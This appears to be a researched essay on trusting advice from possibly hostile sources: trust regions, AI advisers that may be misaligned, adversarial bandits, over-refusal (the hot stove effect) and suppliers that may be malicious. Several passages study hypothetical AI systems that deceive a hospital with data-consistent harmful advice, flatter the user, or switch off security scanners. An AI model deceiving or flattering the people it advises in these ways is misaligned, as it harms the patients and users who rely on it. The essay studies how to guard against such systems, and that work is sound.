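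An agent that thinks its adviser is probably hostile can't gain by doing the opposite of what the adviser says. A hostile adviser who expected this would correctly name the faulty package, just as a friendly one would, so the agent would be wrong every time.

With ten packages, the agent finds the fault only 10% of the time on its own. Following the adviser finds it with probability α, the chance that the adviser is aligned, so the agent should follow the adviser when α is above 1/10. If α is 0.3, the agent should ignore the adviser when there are two packages, but when there are ten, following it triples the agent's chance of finding the fault.

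The difference comes from how easily a hostile adviser can cancel out the truthful reports. With two packages and α at 0.3, it can make the reports uninformative by naming the faulty package in 29% of the cases where it is free to choose, because the reports are then right exactly half the time overall. With ten packages it can't do this, because uninformative reports would be right only 10% of the time, and truthful advisers alone already make the reports right 30% of the time.

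Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N possible states of the world, the minimum alignment probability lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the adviser knows. If the adviser can hold K different beliefs, and none of them is a weighted combination of the others, the minimum is exactly 1/K. Suppose the adviser of the ten-package agent knows only whether the fault is among the first five packages or the last five. The adviser then has two possible beliefs, so the minimum is again 1/2. A direct calculation gives the same result, since an agent that picks a package from the named half is right with probability α/5, which is above 1/10 only when α is above 1/2.

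A report that carries some information may still be too weak to act on. Suppose that removing a sound package breaks the application and gives the agent a payoff of −10, while leaving all ten packages alone gives a payoff of 0. Following the adviser then has an expected payoff of α − 10(1 − α), which is positive only when α is above 10/11. The minimum of 1/10 applies when even slightly better information is useful.

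### Limiting how far a report can move the agent

Many decisions are a matter of degree. Suppose the agent must choose what share of its work, from 0 to 1, to move onto a new package. The right share is 1 if the package is good and 0 if it is harmful, and the agent's loss is the square of the difference between the share it moves and the right share. Its best choice is to move a share equal to the probability that the package is good. The adviser reports that probability, and its true belief is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

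With α at 0.8, three ways of using the reports have these average losses:

| What the agent does | Loss if the adviser is truthful | Loss if it is hostile | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the adviser and moves half its work | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Believes every report | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.283 |
| Believes reports from 0.33 to 0.67 and treats others as the nearer limit | 0.190 | 0.368 | 0.225 |

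Although the adviser is truthful 80% of the time, believing everything it reports is worse than ignoring it, because a hostile adviser reports 1 for packages that are probably harmful and 0 for those that are probably good. The rule in the last row greatly limits this deception and keeps most of the benefit of truthful reports.

The range from 0.33 to 0.67 is the agent's *trust region*, the set of reports it takes at face value. Dworczak and Smolin prove that any optimal rule is equivalent to one that uses a trust region. With two states, the region is an interval that contains the agent's prior belief, and the agent replaces reports outside it with the nearer end. With more states, the agent acts on the belief in the region that would lead to the best action if the report were true. The region can then have a complicated shape, but it can always be chosen to be in one piece.

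In the example, the trust region grows with the alignment probability as follows.

| Alignment probability | Trust region |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 or less | 0.50 only |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 |

Even an adviser that is truthful 99% of the time can't persuade the agent that a package is certainly good, because truthful advisers are rarely that certain and hostile ones would constantly claim to be if the agent believed such claims.

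The limit applies only to the report, so the agent's final belief can go beyond it if the agent has evidence of its own. The agent combines that evidence with the adjusted report by Bayes' rule. For example, if the region's upper end corresponds to odds of 2 to 1 and the agent's own evidence multiplies the odds by 9, the agent ends up at 18 to 1, or about 95%. Dworczak and Smolin apply this to radiology. A hospital could use a model's moderate estimates of the chance of cancer as they are, but treat a near-certain estimate only as strong evidence and ask for another test or a second reading before acting on it as certain.

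Multiplying the loss from using harmful packages by ten barely changes the trust region in the example, which moves from 0.326–0.674 to 0.321–0.671. But the agent acts more cautiously on a given belief. At the upper end of the region, it moves about 17% of its work onto the package instead of 67%.

#### Why the agent doesn't have to commit

The agent gains nothing here by binding itself to a policy in advance, although doing so helped it a lot in the inspection game. With α at 0.8, about 26% of all reports come from truthful advisers whose beliefs are above 0.67, and those beliefs average 0.84. Another 10% come from hostile advisers who report high values although their true beliefs average 0.25. The average belief behind a high report is therefore 0.67, the same value at which the agent's rule caps high reports. Even after receiving a report of 0.95, the agent has no reason to depart from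 the rule.

This works only if hostile advisers spread their lies over the high reports in the right proportions. They are willing to do so because every report above the limit has the same effect on the agent. They don't send moderate reports, which do less damage, so the agent can safely take those at face value. Dworczak and Smolin show in general that the agent can guarantee itself as much as if it had known the hostile adviser's strategy beforehand, if there are finitely many possibilities for the adviser's beliefs and for the agent's private evidence.

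#### Getting the alignment probability wrong

The agent must know α, and it can't learn it from an adviser whose reports it can never check. It might estimate α from the record of similar advisers or from what it knows about how the adviser was built. If α is 0.7 and the agent uses the trust region for 0.9, its average loss is 0.258 in the worst case, slightly more than the 0.250 it would get by ignoring the adviser. If α is 0.9 and the agent uses the region for 0.7, its average loss is 0.218, which is above the best possible 0.203 but well below 0.250.

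An unsure agent should therefore lean towards the narrower region. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024), which compares ways of updating beliefs, similarly finds that reacting too little to information leads to much less harmful mistakes than reacting too much.

### When the only choice is to accept or reject

Dworczak and Smolin show that an agent that can only install a package or refuse it, and has no private information, should generally either follow every report or ignore them all. If some report would make the agent install a package, a hostile adviser can send that report whenever the package is harmful, so disbelieving stronger recommendations to install gives the agent no protection.

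Let G be the average gain from installing the packages that a truthful adviser would recommend, and L the average loss from installing those it would warn against, both counted over all packages offered. The agent should follow the adviser when α is above

max(L, G)/(L + G).

This is never below 1/2, however many states there are. With the usual payoffs of +1 and −10, and an adviser that knows whether each package is good, the thresholds are:

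| Share of packages that are good | G | L | What the agent does without advice | Follow the adviser if α is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 4.0 | Refuse | 0.87 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.5 | Refuse | 0.64 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.3 | Install | 0.76 |

The threshold is lowest near the break-even share of 10/11. When most packages are good, a hostile adviser harms the agent mainly by persuading it to reject good ones.

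### Advice that has to fit known facts

In *Robust Trust*, the agent controls only how it responds to a report. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) lets it control what the adviser sees. In the paper's example, a hospital asks an AI system which patients need a risky treatment. The AI is either fully aligned or tries to do as much harm as possible, and the hospital can't check its predictions for individual patients. But the hospital knows from past data what share of patients needs the treatment, so it would notice if the AI's report contradicted that share.

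| | Dworczak and Smolin | Fudenberg and Liang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent knows | How often a truthful adviser would hold each belief | The overall share of patients who need treatment |
| What limits a false report | Only the agent's response to it | It must match the known share |
| What the agent chooses | How to act on each report | Which patient attributes the adviser can use |
| The agent's private information | Combined with the report and kept from the adviser | None beyond the past data |

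Advice that fits the known data can still do serious harm. Suppose 40% of patients need the treatment, which is worth +1 to a patient who needs it and −1 to one who doesn't. The hospital gives the AI an attribute that 40% of patients have. In the best case, these are exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the hospital treats them for an average payoff of 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI could instead report that no patient with the attribute needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so this report also fits the data. The hospital then treats the 60% who don't need it, for an average payoff of −0.6.

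The hospital can limit the damage by revealing only attributes that apply to a small group. If the attribute applies to just under 20% of patients, the AI can't make the hospital treat everyone else, because that would require more than 40% of all patients to need treatment. The hospital then gains or loses at most 0.2. It should reveal the 40% attribute if the probability that the AI is aligned is above 2/3, the 20% attribute if it is between 1/2 and 2/3, and nothing if it is below 1/2. In an April 2026 version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang let the hospital cap the number of treatments directly. Any increase in the best case then reduces the worst case by the same amount.

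Sometimes the hospital knows roughly how informative an attribute can be. It should then prefer one that can prove a patient needs treatment but can't prove that a patient doesn't, so that a hostile AI cannot point to a group in which treatment is sure to be useless. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the AI is equally likely to be aligned or hostile. An attribute without these limits is worth nothing on average. The best limited attribute singles out 16% of patients, and at least 16% of any group it defines must need treatment. It is worth about 0.027. With the same 30% needing treatment, the AI is of some use whenever its probability of being aligned is above 29%, though the benefit is tiny near that figure.

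*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also recommends limiting what an AI system decides. It proves that handing over every decision requires the system's values to match the user's nearly perfectly. Handing over only particular kinds of decisions can be worthwhile even with moderate misalignment, if the system is sufficiently more knowledgeable or capable than the user.

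### Whether an agent should ever be exploitable

An agent with a trust region knowingly lets liars harm it. In the example with α at 0.8, a hostile adviser raises its average loss from 0.250 to 0.368. Some people argue that an ideal agent would never allow this, because acting on a false report in a way that benefits the liar gives people a reason to lie to it.

The problem is most obvious in a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a small payment and promises an enormous reward in return. If the agent gives every such promise a one in a million chance of being true, paying 1 for a promised 10 million has an expected net gain of 9, so a swindler can get the payment by promising enough. *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks for a prior (a way of assigning initial probabilities) that would resist this. It should reduce to an ordinary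 prior when nobody is trying to deceive the agent, and heavily penalise deception by less intelligent adversaries. The post accepts that the agent could not tell a vastly more intelligent adversary from an honest counterpart.

A comment on the post suggests that the agent's belief in a bet should shrink at least as fast as 1/X as the bet's expected value X grows. If the agent gave a promise of X a probability of at most 0.5/X, no promise would be worth more than 0.5 to it, so it would never pay 1, but it would also turn down every genuine opportunity of this kind. Another comment objects that the standard theoretical prior needs no special correction because it already covers every world a computer could simulate, including those with hostile agents. But that prior cannot be computed, so a real agent needs cruder rules.

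The case for immunity is stronger when α, the share of advisers who are truthful, depends on what the agent does. Suppose 85% of packages are good and 80% of advisers are truthful. Following advice is then worth 0.85 × 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.38 per package. If dishonest advisers learn that the agent follows advice, they will seek it out. Once this lowers α to 0.6, following advice is worth −0.09 per package and the agent should refuse. An agent known to ignore unverifiable advice wouldn't have attracted dishonest advisers.

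Capable adversaries can also attack whatever the agent uses to judge its advisers. *Paranoia*, another LessWrong post, describes a market with dishonest used-car dealers, dishonest inspectors and dishonest agencies that rate the inspectors, and concludes that nobody has a clear solution. The trust region partly addresses this problem, because its guarantee holds even if the hostile adviser knows the exact rule. But it does not help if the adversary has faked the evidence from which the agent estimated α.

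However, full immunity means ignoring all unverifiable advice that a liar could profit from, however rare liars are. Suppose 99.9% of advisers are truthful in the example where the agent decides how much work to move. With the right trust region, the agent gains about 0.083 on average from truthful reports and loses about 0.0005 to hostile ones. An immune agent would forgo the 0.083 gain to avoid the 0.0005 loss. Even when α is 0.8, the agent gains 0.048 from truthful advisers and loses 0.024 to hostile ones.

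Bookmakers make a similar choice. According to *Bets and updating*, they worry about losing money to well-informed bettors but also want their bets, which show where the odds are wrong. They therefore accept only small bets from them and adjust the odds afterwards. *Lying in negotiations* mentions a stricter compromise, in which an agent makes only non-exploitable trades with parties whose aims it can't discover.

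Whether to tolerate some exploitation depends mainly on these conditions:

- **Whether trust attracts liars.** If α stays the same whatever the agent does, refusing to be exploited has no deterrent effect, and the agent should simply compare average payoffs. If α falls as the agent trusts more, it should use the value α will have once advisers know its policy. Commitment then becomes valuable again, which Dworczak and Smolin's result rules out only for a fixed α.
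- **What liars want.** Someone who lies for profit will stop if lying doesn't pay. An adviser whose only aim is to harm the agent has no profit to lose, so the agent can only limit the damage.
- **How bad one lie can be.** Averages are a poor guide if acting on a single false report could ruin the agent.
- **How well the agent does alone.** Immunity costs little if the agent's own judgement is nearly as good as the adviser's, and a great deal if the agent would otherwise be guessing.

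The case for complete immunity to exploitation therefore holds only if liars respond quickly to incentives or the agent couldn't survive the losses. When losses are moderate and the supply of honest advisers is fairly stable, some exploitation is worth accepting.

### What agreement reveals

An agent that never learns the right answers can still compare the adviser's answers with its own. Suppose it answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, the adviser is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

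0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

An adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees with the agent on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees on 54%. The agent can therefore estimate an adviser's accuracy from agreement alone, but it needs about 300 questions with each adviser to tell these two apart with reasonable confidence, compared with about 40 if it learned the right answers. If the agent only guessed, every adviser would agree with it half the time, and it would learn nothing about their accuracy.

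Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested whether people choose advisers in this way. In nine online experiments, 360 participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots or answered questions about the dates of historical events. They received advice from two computer-generated advisers in turn, then chose which to consult on further questions. Only some groups learned the right answers during the first part. The table gives the average share of choices.

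| Adviser chosen | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The more accurate over the less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| The more agreeable over the less agreeable | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| The agreeable over the accurate | 46% | 51% | 17% |

Without being told the right answers, people could pick out the more accurate adviser in the dots task but not in the dates task. In the dates task, their own answers were right only 59% of the time, so the more accurate adviser agreed with them only about 4 percentage points more often than the other did, and they had 15 questions with each adviser in which to notice the difference. Without feedback, people in both tasks also preferred the adviser who agreed with them more often.

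The last row doesn't fit the idea that people use agreement alone as a stand-in for accuracy. In the dots task, one adviser was right 80% of the time and agreed with participants 63% of the time, while the other was right 63% of the time and agreed 80% of the time. People who relied on agreement alone would have chosen the second adviser, but preferences varied widely, with some people always choosing one adviser and some always choosing the other. With feedback, participants clearly preferred the more accurate adviser.

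#### When agreement misleads

The calculation fails if the agent and the adviser make the same mistakes. Two copies of one language model might agree on every question and both be wrong 30% of the time. An adviser that was always right would agree with this agent only 70% of the time, and an adviser with independent errors would agree no more often than that. A higher rate of agreement therefore suggests shared errors or flattery, if the agent knows its own accuracy.

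A careful flatterer can stay below that limit. If it sees the agent's answers and endorses a random 70% of them, the formula gives it an accuracy of 100%. But it is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, less often than the agent, which is right 70% of the time.

The agent might catch this flatterer by comparing how often the adviser agrees when the agent is confident with how often it agrees when the agent is unsure. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time when confident and 55% when unsure. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with 74% of the agent's confident answers but only 53% of its unsure ones, while the flatterer agrees with 70% of both. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that some of their participants may have noticed something similar and become suspicious of an adviser who agreed with them even when they were very unsure.

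The agent can make flattery harder by not revealing its answer or confidence until the adviser has reported. This doesn't help if the adviser can predict the answer, or if the agent and the adviser learned the same mistake from the same source. It also doesn't expose the adviser Sobel describes, which answers honestly until it would gain enough from a lie.

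## How long to refuse, and when to try again

An agent that thinks too well of a supplier soon discovers its mistake by dealing with it, but an agent that thinks too badly of a supplier stops dealing with it and so never finds out. Psychologists call this the *hot stove effect*, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

Denrell proves that the effect doesn't require complete refusal, only that the agent try fewer packages after a bad start than after a good one. In his example, payoffs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent tries two packages, then ten more if the first two averaged above 0, or one more if they didn't. The expected average of all the payoffs it has seen is then −0.141, and 58.7% of such agents end up with an average below 0.

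If the first two packages average +1, the agent tries ten more, which dilute the early results to an expected final average of 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the agent tries only one more, and the expected final average is −0.67. Denrell's formula gives the following errors for different numbers of additional packages tried after a bad start.

| Further packages after a bad start | Average error |
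| --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.235 |
| 1 | −0.141 |
| 4 | −0.047 |
| 10 | 0 |

A few extra trials therefore remove most of the bias.

A Bayesian agent gives less weight to small samples, but this only partly solves the problem. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' beliefs are right on average. But if they sample more when they are more optimistic, and payoffs and prior both follow bell curves, most of them end up expecting less than they did at the start. Something similar happens with packages. Suppose half of all suppliers are benign and half are hostile. Benign suppliers send clean packages 70% of the time, and hostile ones 30% of the time. The agent tries one package, and tries two more only if the first was clean.

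| Result | Probability | Final belief that the supplier is benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First package harmful, agent stops | 50% | 0.30 |
| One clean, then two harmful | 10.5% | 0.30 |
| One clean, then one of each | 21% | 0.70 |
| Three clean | 18.5% | 0.93 |

The average belief is still 0.50, but 60.5% of agents finish below it. Some agents that started well change their minds later, and those that started badly never do.

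### Learners that never explore

A *greedy* learner always chooses what has looked best so far. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of customers who each see every earlier result and then choose one of two products. If they all choose the product with the better average result, the probability that nearly everyone ends up choosing the worse product is roughly proportional to the difference in quality between the two. The expected loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of customers, whereas with good bandit methods it grows only with the logarithm of that number. Customers who are pessimistic about uncertain products do no better than greedy ones.

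Banihashem and colleagues show that as customers become more optimistic, the part of the loss that grows with the number of customers shrinks exponentially. This holds even if only a small share of customers are optimistic, although a fixed part of the loss is then larger.

An agent dealing with one supplier can choose how optimistic to be by deciding how large a net loss to tolerate. Suppose the agent gains 1 from each clean package and loses 1 from each harmful one. Suppose also that 70% of a good supplier's packages are clean, compared with 30% of a bad supplier's.

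| Agent stops when its net loss reaches | Chance of dropping a good supplier | Loss to a bad supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 43% | 1 |
| 3 | 8% | 3 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 5 |

The first row shows the greedy agent, which quits as soon as its average result is negative. It loses very little to bad suppliers, but it permanently drops 43% of the good ones.

### Why people trust too little

In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested whether people make this mistake. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one with money. According to Jeremy Dean's summary, *The Trust Gap*, there were 120 participants and 56 videos, and the stake was €7.50. If a participant handed over the stake, it grew to €30, and the stranger could return half or keep everything. Trusting was therefore profitable on average if more than 50% of strangers returned half.

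In one experiment, participants chose whether to hand money to strangers. They estimated that 52% of the strangers would prove trustworthy, but the true figure was 80%. One group never learned what the strangers had decided, another learned only about the strangers it had trusted, and a third learned about all of them. The third group raised its estimate to 71% and handed over the money about 70% of the time. The other two groups remained more cynical.

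The second group was in the package agent's position. Its members saw many strangers return the money but still didn't conclude that most people would. They may have attributed the returns to their own skill at picking honest faces.

A later review, *Trust as a personal resource* (Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, 2025), says that the bias vanished in the third group, though by Dean's figures that group's estimate was still nine points too low. The review reports that across many such games about 75% of people prove trustworthy, and that participants underestimate this by 20% to 30%. The same happened in all 51 seminars the team ran with senior managers of an international bank.

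The review recommends trusting people in general while watching for signs of untrustworthiness. It cites long-term studies in which more trusting people later earned more, but also a study that found no significant effect. Such studies cannot fully rule out other causes of the higher earnings.

Underestimating how honest others are may also be a sensible precaution. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions the argument that people do this to avoid harmful mistakes. Whether it is sensible depends on the stakes. In the trust game, someone who believes that 45% of strangers are honest will refuse a deal that costs €7.50 and returns €12 on average. But if an honest supplier brings a gain of 1 and a dishonest one a loss of 10, a single dealing breaks even only when 91% of suppliers are honest, so the agent should refuse it whether it believes that 45% or 80% are.

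### Refusing a whole group

The damage is greater when the agent judges a group by one member. Suppose suppliers come from ten regions, and 80% of the suppliers in each region are benign. If the agent tries one supplier from each region and permanently rejects any region whose first supplier is hostile, it will reject two regions on average and never deal with the benign suppliers there.

Psychologists have used similar models to explain prejudice. Allidina and Cunningham (2021), in *Avoidance Begets Avoidance*, trace persistent negative stereotypes to ordinary approach and avoidance, without assuming that anyone wants to think badly of a group. *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes with Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* combines experiments on people with a contextual bandit model. Outside the laboratory, Meleady and Forder (2019), in *When contact goes wrong*, found that people in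 Britain who reported bad encounters with European immigrants tended to avoid further contact with them, though their survey can't show which came first.

Simulated agents that start without prejudice can develop such a preference. In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* (2025), Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained eight red and eight blue agents on a game in which colour did not affect the rewards. The agents came to prefer partners of their own colour because they had more experience with them. The preference faded as they dealt with the other group, and stayed strongest when a wall let the groups see each other but not interact.

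### What a one-strike rule loses

Permanently refusing any supplier after one harmful package eventually excludes every supplier that makes mistakes. If a benign supplier accidentally causes harm in 10% of dealings, it has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of avoiding a ban for 20 dealings, so the rule bans 88% of such suppliers within that time.

A one-strike rule also ignores the supplier's record, treating a supplier whose first package is harmful the same as one that sent ten clean packages before a harmful one. In the opening section, 10% of packages from benign suppliers and 50% from hostile ones are harmful. At those rates, each clean package multiplies the odds that the supplier is benign by 1.8, and each harmful one divides them by 5. Ten clean packages therefore multiply the odds by 357. A harmful package after that reduces the figure to 71, so the agent should still think far better of the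 supplier than it did at the start. If the first package is harmful, the odds fall to a fifth of their starting value.

The agent could instead refuse a supplier once the odds fall to a twentieth of their starting value. To compare the rules, suppose backups limit the loss from a harmful package to 3. A package is then worth 0.6 on average from a benign supplier and −1 from a hostile one.

| When the agent stops | Benign suppliers banned within 20 dealings | Average number of packages from a hostile supplier | Payoff over 100 offers, benign | Payoff, hostile |
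| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First harmful package | 88% | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| Second | 61% | 4 | 12 | −4 |
| Third | 32% | 6 | 18 | −6 |
| Odds down to a twentieth | 3% | 7 | 58 | −7 |

Allowing more strikes only postpones the problem, because a benign supplier will eventually reach any fixed limit. Under the odds rule, clean packages offset harmful ones, so about 97% of benign suppliers never trigger it, however long they deal with the agent.

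A strategist could exploit this forgiveness. After 100 clean packages, it could send 39 harmful ones in a row before the odds fell far enough for a ban, and the agent would lose 117, more than the 100 it had gained. The agent can prevent this by capping the odds. If they can never rise above 20 times their starting value, four harmful packages in a row always lead to a ban. The agent will then occasionally ban a benign supplier by mistake, but the chance of four accidents in a row is only 1 in 10,000.

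### How long a block should last

A refusal doesn't have to be permanent. How long it should last depends on why the agent might want to deal again.

One reason is that the agent's early judgements are unreliable. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) studies n honest agents who divide K options among themselves and recommend the best ones they find to each other, alongside m malicious agents who recommend whatever they like. If the honest agents follow every recommendation, a single malicious agent can make them test all the bad options, and they gain little from working together.

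The remedy is for the agent to block a source after each bad recommendation, for longer each time. If the recommendation in period t turns out badly, the agent ignores the source until period t². A source that gives bad advice in period 10 can try again in period 100. If its advice is bad every time, its next chances come in period 10,000 and period 100 million, so it can mislead the agent only three times in a million periods. An honest source that makes an early mistake can return soon, which matters because it may be the one that knows the best option.

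With this rule, each honest agent's regret is on the order of (m + K/n) log T/Δ, where T is the number of periods and Δ is the gap between the best two options. For an agent working alone, K replaces m + K/n. With 100 options (K), 20 honest agents (n) and five malicious ones (m), this factor is 10 instead of 100. Vial and colleagues compare their rule with the website Stack Exchange's suggested suspensions of 7, 30 and 365 days for repeated violations.

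The rule can fail badly when agents don't all communicate with each other. In *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022) put the honest agents in a line, where each talks only to its neighbours and to one malicious agent. The malicious agent can make honest agents repeatedly block each other, so that news of the best option hardly spreads. With ten agents and ten options, the agent at the end of the line might wait about a trillion periods to hear of it, ignoring constants.

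A revised rule fixes this. The agent blocks a source for a bad recommendation only if its own opinion about the best option hasn't changed recently, because an agent that is still changing its mind can't reliably tell bad advice from good. Under this rule, the best option spreads quickly, and only the malicious agents directly connected to an honest agent affect that agent's long-run regret.

#### When the counterpart may have changed

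The agent may also deal again because the supplier could be different now. Suppose there is a 5% chance each period that new managers take over, and 80% of managers are benign. If the agent starts refusing when its belief is 0.05, then after k periods its belief is

0.8 − 0.75 × 0.95ᵏ.

With the payoffs in the table above, a single dealing breaks even at a belief of 0.625, which the agent reaches after 29 periods. If managers change with a probability of only 1% per period, the agent has to wait 145 periods. If they never change, the agent has no reason to try again just because time has passed.

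#### When refusal is a deterrent

With a strategist, the refusal has to last long enough to make betrayal unprofitable. The supplier discussed earlier earned 0.2 from each honest package or 3 from one betrayal, and had a discount factor of 0.95. If the agent refuses the supplier for N periods after a betrayal and then resumes, the supplier gives up honest business worth 4(1 − 0.95^(N+1)), which is more than 3 when N is at least 27. A permanent ban is therefore unnecessary. If betrayal earned 3.9, the refusal would have to last 71 periods. If it earned more than 4, even a permanent refusal wouldn't deter the supplier.

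A deterrent this long is very wasteful when the harm is accidental. A benign supplier that does harm in 10% of dealings would supply ten packages on average before each refusal of 27 periods, so the agent would refuse it 73% of the time. The agent should try to find out whether the supplier gained anything from the harm before deciding how long to refuse.

### When some collaborators are always hostile

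Blocking works because the agent can trace a bad result to a particular source. If it has to pool reports and can't tell which are false, adding more collaborators has limited value. *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) models M collaborators, a share α of whom are hostile. With its method, regret is about α + 1/√M times that of an agent working alone, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

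With 100 honest collaborators, the factor is 0.1. If 10% are hostile, it rises to 0.2, and with 10,000 collaborators and the same hostile share, it is still 0.11. Honest collaborators' errors cancel out as the group grows, but the number of liars grows too, and they can all lie in the same direction. Mitra and colleagues prove that some loss proportional to α is unavoidable, however many collaborators there are, at least for methods that have everyone choose the same option at the same time.

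*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026) studies agents that discard the highest and lowest reports from their neighbours and average the rest. Each agent must know an upper limit, below one half, on the hostile share. The paper's bound on regret includes a factor of 1/(1 − 2α), where α is now that limit. The factor is 1.25 at 10%, 5 at 40% and 50 at 49%. The rest of the bound keeps falling as the agent gains neighbours, with no floor like the one Mitra and colleagues found. The two models differ, but an agent with very many neighbours would be unwise to rely on the more optimistic result.

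### Learning from other people's reports

While the agent refuses a supplier, it can still hear about that supplier from others, but people are more likely to report harm than good service. Grayson, Feinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Ironic effects of prosocial gossip in driving inaccurate social perceptions*, reanalysed a game in which 216 people played in groups of four. Each player received 10 points and could put some of them into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Players could then write a note about one member of their group.

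About 10% of players contributed nothing and 26% contributed everything, yet players wrote 117 negative notes, 42 positive ones and 24 neutral ones. Every note was about free-riders in 18 of the 19 groups that had one, but every note was about players who gave everything in only 6 of the 35 groups that had such a player.

Grayson and colleagues then showed some of these notes to new participants, who estimated the original players' contributions to be 23% below the true average. Participants who saw the actual contributions, or no information at all, also guessed too low, but by much less. The readers' distrust was mostly limited to the people the notes described, since the notes didn't detectably change what readers expected from their own groups on average or how much they contributed themselves.

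An agent that treats such reports as a representative sample can mistake a benign supplier for a hostile one. Suppose 100 customers each install one package, and ten of the packages do harm. If customers report 90% of harmful packages but only 10% of clean ones, the agent sees nine reports of each kind. The harm rate then appears to be 50%, which would divide the agent's odds that the supplier is benign by about 10,000. If the agent knows the reporting rates, it can estimate that about ten packages were harmful and 90 were clean. Otherwise, it should ask how many packages the customers installed in total.

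Watching what other customers choose can be just as misleading. In *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning*, people who had never seen a stereotype watched others who had learned it choose between members of two groups, and they picked up the same preference. If ten customers avoid a supplier, but the other nine do so because they saw the first one avoid it, the agent has evidence from only one customer.

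### Signs of refusing or trusting too much

An agent's policy has probably become a habit if results no longer affect it. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova studied this in a laboratory experiment with 307 participants (*Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, 2026). Participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. A computerised adviser was equally likely to be always right or right only half the time. The first piece of advice was free, and participants could then buy advice from the same adviser about a second ball for 5 points. A correct guess earned 500 points.

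A perfect adviser says "green" more often than a defective one, so the first answer is evidence of the adviser's quality. With six green balls, the second piece of advice was worth 86 points after "green" and 61 after "blue". With seven, it was worth 46 after "green" and nothing after "blue". But participants' purchases didn't depend on the first answer. Between 22% and 34% of them, depending on the treatment, bought all the advice or none of it, and about half didn't change their opinion of the adviser. Other participants tended to repeat their previous decision if they had then guessed correctly, even though they had a new adviser in every round.

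In this case, always buying wasted at most 5 points at a time, while never buying could give up more than 80. An agent with a fixed policy should at least work out which of its two mistakes would be larger.

A more specific sign of over-refusal is that the agent has banned many more suppliers than are likely to be hostile. If it believes that 20% of suppliers are hostile and has banned 60% of those it tried, most of its bans must be mistakes. Another sign is that it can't say what evidence would make it reconsider. A third is that customers who kept dealing with a banned supplier have good records when all their dealings are counted, including the uneventful ones.

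An agent that trusts too much tends to explain each harmful package separately. Any one could be an accident, but a benign supplier with a 10% harm rate has less than a 1% chance of sending three harmful packages in five. The agent should also worry if harm occurs mainly in its most valuable dealings, or if a supplier's reputation has become so good that no plausible result would change the agent's decision. Language-model agents that commit to a peer after a few good answers have the same problem.

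### Retrying cheaply, and refusing for good

The least risky way to reconsider a refusal is to inspect a random sample of the packages the agent would have refused, without installing them. This gives the agent the information that the third group in the trust experiment had. Suppose the odds that a supplier is benign have fallen to 1 to 20, and each inspection reveals any harm but lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5. Six clean inspections raise the odds to 1.7 to 1, which is just enough to justify dealing with the supplier, given the payoffs used above. The inspections lower the agent's payoff by 3 in total, which a benign supplier would make up for with five packages on average.

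If the agent can't inspect the packages, it can install one where a harmful package could do little damage, or ask a customer who is still dealing with the supplier for a complete record of their dealings. The agent should set the date of the next trial when it starts refusing, since otherwise nothing will remind it to check. A strategist could pass any of these tests, so the agent should still limit the size of its dealings after a successful trial.

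A permanent ban is right when another package could ruin the agent and the agent can neither inspect it nor limit the damage. A ban is also right when the harm is very unlikely to have been an accident. Suppose one in 100,000 packages from benign suppliers switches off the agent's security scanner, compared with one in 100 from hostile suppliers. If a package does this, the odds that its supplier is benign fall by a factor of 1,000. A supplier that started at even odds and then sent ten clean packages is left at 0.36 to 1. More clean packages could raise the odds again, but a supplier capable of this can send as many as it needs to. A ban is also right when the agent can easily switch to an equally good supplier, because it then loses almost nothing even if the ban is a mistake.
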